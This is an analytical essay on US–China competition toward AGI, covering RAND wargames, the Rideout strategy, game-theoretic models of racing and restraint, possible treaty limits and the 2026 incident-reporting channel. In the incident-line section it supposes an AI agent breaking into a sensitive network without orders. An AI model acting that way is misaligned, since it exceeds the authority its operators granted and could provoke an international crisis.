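A government that hears its rival may soon build AGI has to respond before anyone can tell how valuable AGI would be. RAND studies such decisions in a series of exercises called Day After AGI, which simulate a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion, and the participants weigh options from their staffs and recommend one to the president.

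### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, they learned that a leading American AI company had passed a performance threshold it called AGI, and that it wanted direct government support.

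Participants had to decide whether to believe either claim, and they wanted the government to be able to do this quickly. They also debated what was holding American companies back. Many favoured capital investment and looser energy regulations, and some suggested giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

Participants' beliefs about the advantage of reaching AGI first strongly influenced what they recommended. Those who thought the first country would gain such an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The belief also affected how seriously participants considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about AI's risks to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

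Belief in a military advantage from advanced AI can cause a crisis even if the advantage does not exist. If Fearon is right that AGI is unlikely to let any state escape nuclear retaliation, the exercise participants who favoured drastic steps would have risked a confrontation for very little gain.

The exercises are weak evidence of what a real government would do. Participants played only the American side, so no Chinese team could respond to their decisions, and those decisions had no real consequences. Believing in a decisive advantage may lead people to favour confronting China, but people who already favour confrontation may also find such an advantage easier to believe in. To separate these effects, RAND would have to give randomly chosen groups different briefings on the size of the advantage.

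The exercises also involve few people. Viral Uplift, one of RAND's other scenarios along with Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency, begins with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report that ten Viral Uplift exercises involved 119 people, or about 12 each. At that size, six runs of Two Moonshots would have involved about 70. RAND's Rich Girven fairly describes the exercises as a source of feedback for a field that is "still largely speculative".

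### Riding out a rival's lead

In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it and retaliating afterwards. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply this idea to AI in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, drawing on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, of which the missile submarine is the obvious example.

Frelinger and Mueller consider an all-out race to AGI dangerous in itself, because those racing expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their two-part strategy is meant to prepare the United States for several possible outcomes, including one in which a rival gets ahead.

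The first is to make the American AI industry more resilient, which should deter attacks on it and keep progress going if one happens. This would probably mean spare computing power at distant sites, backup electricity and extra copies of models and data. Amazon permanently lost data that was stored in only one of its zones in the Emirates, which shows how much a second copy can matter. But every extra copy of a model's weights is another one for spies to steal, so resilience against missiles can conflict with secrecy.

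RAND (2026) also argues that the economic value of AI to a country depends on how much of the benefit remains after accidents, misuse and wider disruption. For example, a country that gains 100 from AI and loses 40 to these harms is worse off than one that gains 80 and loses 10.

The second part of Rideout is to develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled weapons, which may change quickly and could tempt the rival into aggression. The window test shows why this doesn't require winning the race. Suppose a rival leads the United States by 18 months in AI, and each country needs 24 months to turn its AI into a weapon. The United States would then have its own weapon 42 months after the rival starts building. If it notices the rival's work after 12 months and needs 36 more to field a counter, the counter would be ready at 48 months. The rival's window would therefore run from month 24, when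 its weapon is ready, to month 42, when the United States has its own, a total of 18 months.

If the United States cut its lag in AI by 6 months, the window would shrink to 12 months. If it instead prepared well enough to field the counter in 12 months, the window would be min(18 + 24, 12 + 12) − 24 = 0 months, even though the United States would still be 18 months behind in AI.

Rideout also avoids the main weakness of MAIM, a strategy of threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

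### The case for a stronger hand

Amodei places more importance on having the lead. He expects states to negotiate the rules of a world with powerful AI, and he wants democracies to have more bargaining power when they do. A state that has only made itself hard to defeat can reject a bad offer, but it has less to trade for a good one. Rideout could therefore preserve American independence but still let China write many of the rules.

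In the closest historical test of this argument, the Soviet Union did not accept the Baruch Plan despite the American atomic monopoly. A weaker state may prefer to wait or catch up in secret if it thinks its rival's lead is temporary.

A government can pursue both aims, since a leader also benefits from being hard to attack. The aims conflict when money is short, or when speed creates a vulnerability. Putting every available chip into one data centre might speed up training, but it would give a rival a single target.

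### How slowly strategic forces change

A more serious objection is that resilience could come too late if AI progresses very fast. Amodei told Patel that he is 90 percent confident of having what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and some military programmes take longer than that.

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) uses the Columbia-class missile submarine as an example of how long nuclear forces take to build. Construction of the first one formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. A submarine begun in 2026 that took the same 11 years would be ready in 2037, and designing it would take additional time. Even modest changes to existing warheads typically take about a decade. The Columbia class should serve until late this century, so its designers have to guess what sensors will be able to detect many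 decades from now.

Generous and his co-authors, who wrote for Los Alamos National Laboratory, argue that defence planners have relied on weapons development keeping pace with scientific progress, and that AI will end this. They point out that researchers used to find about 2,500 new stable inorganic compounds a year, and that an AI system found nearly 400,000 at once, about 160 years' worth at the old rate.

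This is good evidence that AI can speed up the search for designs, but much weaker evidence that it can speed up building them. Someone still has to make a new compound, test it in seawater and turn it into a hull. The same obstacles slow an attacker that needs satellites or underwater drones. But an attacker could find and exploit a software flaw within weeks, long before a shipyard could respond.

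### Cheaper and faster counters

A threatened state therefore needs responses that do not depend on new submarines or warheads. Several use equipment that it already has or could buy quickly:

- keep more of the existing submarines at sea, as far as crews and maintenance allow;
- disperse mobile launchers and prepare hiding places and decoys for them;
- search the command system for flaws with the best available AI, and repair them;
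- add simple backup communications and practise working without the main ones;
- prepare weapons that an attacker would have to defeat in a different way.

Generous and colleagues favour the last of these. They note that the United States has developed many weapons that it chose not to deploy, and that these lack the weaknesses of its present forces. If an AI breakthrough had a 30 percent chance of defeating any one type of retaliation, and a state had three types that failed independently, the chance of losing all three would be 0.3³, or about 3 percent. They admit that this approach could start an arms race, because a rival that saw the new weapons could not be sure they were only for retaliation.

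AI could also help find counters. Generous and his co-authors estimate that a small team of mathematicians might spend about a million dollars developing one promising but unlikely idea for breaking codes. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars, or less than a dollar each. The agents would be worth using even if each idea were a million times less likely to work than the mathematicians' idea.

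That calculation holds only if ideas are also quick and easy to check. A computer can test a code-breaking method in seconds, but a navy has to test a new sonar method or decoy at sea. A defender has some advantage because it can test a decoy against its own sensors, while an attacker has to guess how a hidden submarine would behave.

They also want the American nuclear laboratories to have a large computing facility for finding threats before a rival does. Their laboratory would benefit from the money, but the proposal addresses a real weakness. If a decoy takes six months to prepare, a state has to know well in advance that it needs one.

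If AI advances fast enough, a state has to prepare even a quick counter in advance. Suppose the rival leads by 12 months and can build a weapon in 12 months. The threatened state notices after 6 months and needs 12 more to respond, so the window is min(12 + 12, 6 + 12) − 12 = 6 months. If the state has already built the counter and only has to switch it on, the window is min(12 + 12, 6 + 0) − 12 = −6 months, meaning the counter is active 6 months before the weapon is ready. But the state would have to pay for the counter without knowing whether the threat would ever appear, which Generous and colleagues note governments have always been reluctant to do.

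### When restraint pays

If neither side trusts its preparations, both might do better by slowing down. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use a simple game to work out when a mutual slowdown would be stable. Two states each choose whether to develop AI carefully or to move faster and pay less attention to risk. Neither knows the other's choice, and one of them is certain to build AGI.

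The first state to build advanced AI gets A and the second gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one speeds up, the other's chance of being first falls to *x*. If either speeds up, both lose *c*, which represents the harm from disasters such as losing control of the AI or a war between great powers.

When the rival is careful, a state that is also careful gets 0.5A + 0.5B on average. Speeding up would give it (1 − *x*)A + *x*B − *c*, which is better when

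**(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) > *c***

The left side is what a state gains from better odds of coming first. If A is 100, B is 20 and *x* is 0.2, this gain is 0.3 × 80, or 24. At a cost of 10, both states race and each gets 50, although each would get 60 if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state's best choice leaves both worse off.

At a cost of 40, neither state gains by speeding up while the other holds back. But a race is also stable, because a state that expects its rival to speed up gets 20 by doing the same and −4 by holding back. With these numbers, a state should hold back only if it is more than 60 percent sure (24 ÷ 40) that its rival will too. Abraham and colleagues therefore consider it essential to have ways of verifying restraint.

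Secure nuclear forces could help as much as inspectors. If the losing state could still deter its rival, B might be 60 instead of 20. The gain from speeding up would then fall to 0.3 × 40 = 12, and a state would need to be only 30 percent sure of its rival's restraint. Rideout could therefore make restraint easier, although Frelinger and Mueller do not intend it to slow the race.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which states choose repeatedly until AGI arrives and earn money from ordinary AI in the meantime. In the earlier case with a cost of 10, speeding up gains a state 14 if AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable only if careful development earns at least 14 × 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.6, more per round than speeding up alone. At a 50 percent chance, it would have to earn at least 14 more. Restraint therefore gets harder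 as AGI seems closer, which is an argument for negotiating early.

But careful development may earn less in the meantime, because customers pay for better models. Ordinary profits would then be another reason to race. A state could threaten to race permanently if its rival cheated, though only if it could detect the cheating.

The game leaves out much of the real contest. It assumes that both states have the same information and payoffs, and that the cost is no higher if both speed up than if only one does. China may also care more about using AI widely than about building it first, which would make *A* and *B* different for each side. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and proliferation, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

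### What a treaty could limit

States could limit the weapons and operations that AI might make effective against nuclear forces without having to agree on the pace of AI research.

| Possible limit | Whether a rival could check it | What the leader would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptors in orbit | Mostly, because it would see the launches and satellites | A shield against surviving missiles |
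| Submarine hunting in agreed areas | Partly, with its own seabed sensors | A chance to track missile submarines, and attack submarines in the same waters |
| Intrusion into nuclear command networks | Hardly, because finding no intruder proves little | Intelligence as well as a means of attack |
| Computing power for training AI | Partly, because it can see data centres but not how companies use them | Some of its lead in AI |

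The first row has a precedent in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep their missile defences very small so that each could still retaliate. The talks took about two and a half years, several times as long as the average Chinese lag in AI. A treaty that capped a particular level of AI capability could therefore be out of date before anyone signed it. A limit on orbital interceptors would last longer, because they take years to build and are hard to hide.

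The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted defences against smaller states. A leader in AI might refuse a new treaty for similar reasons, or because it expected to gain more from its lead than from its rival's promise. It might also refuse to let inspectors see how its best models work. The trailing state also has a reason to refuse, because a cap could keep it permanently in second place.

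Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. He also thinks President Trump is more willing to allow talks because he is confident in the American lead. A lead may therefore help talks begin while making it harder to agree on limits.

### What the US–China dialogue has produced

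Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026. American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the summit, but it ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*. The two governments then announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and expected it to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Beijing calls it the China-US AI Dialogue.

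An incident line would be most useful if an AI agent broke into a sensitive network without orders because the government responsible could quickly explain that it was not attacking. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room*, the policy analyst Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly. But the explanation would help only if the other side believed it, and a state planning a real attack would have good reason to call it an accident.

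The US and Chinese armed forces are holding separate talks. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that a working group on crisis communication met for the first time in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreement. An earlier hotline was unavailable when tension was high, because China suspended it in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and did not agree to restore it until November 2023.

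Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the Chinese account of the meeting included promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on basic safety rules, but BigGo Finance is an aggregator, so its report is weak evidence of a commitment.

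Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported the most specific result the next day, saying the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This covers far more decisions than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. But involvement is a weaker requirement than control, since even an officer who approves a target list in ten seconds is involved in the decision.

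None of these announcements limits interceptors, submarine hunting, cyber intrusion or the training of new models. Washington tightened restrictions on AI chips days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times expects the leaders to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).
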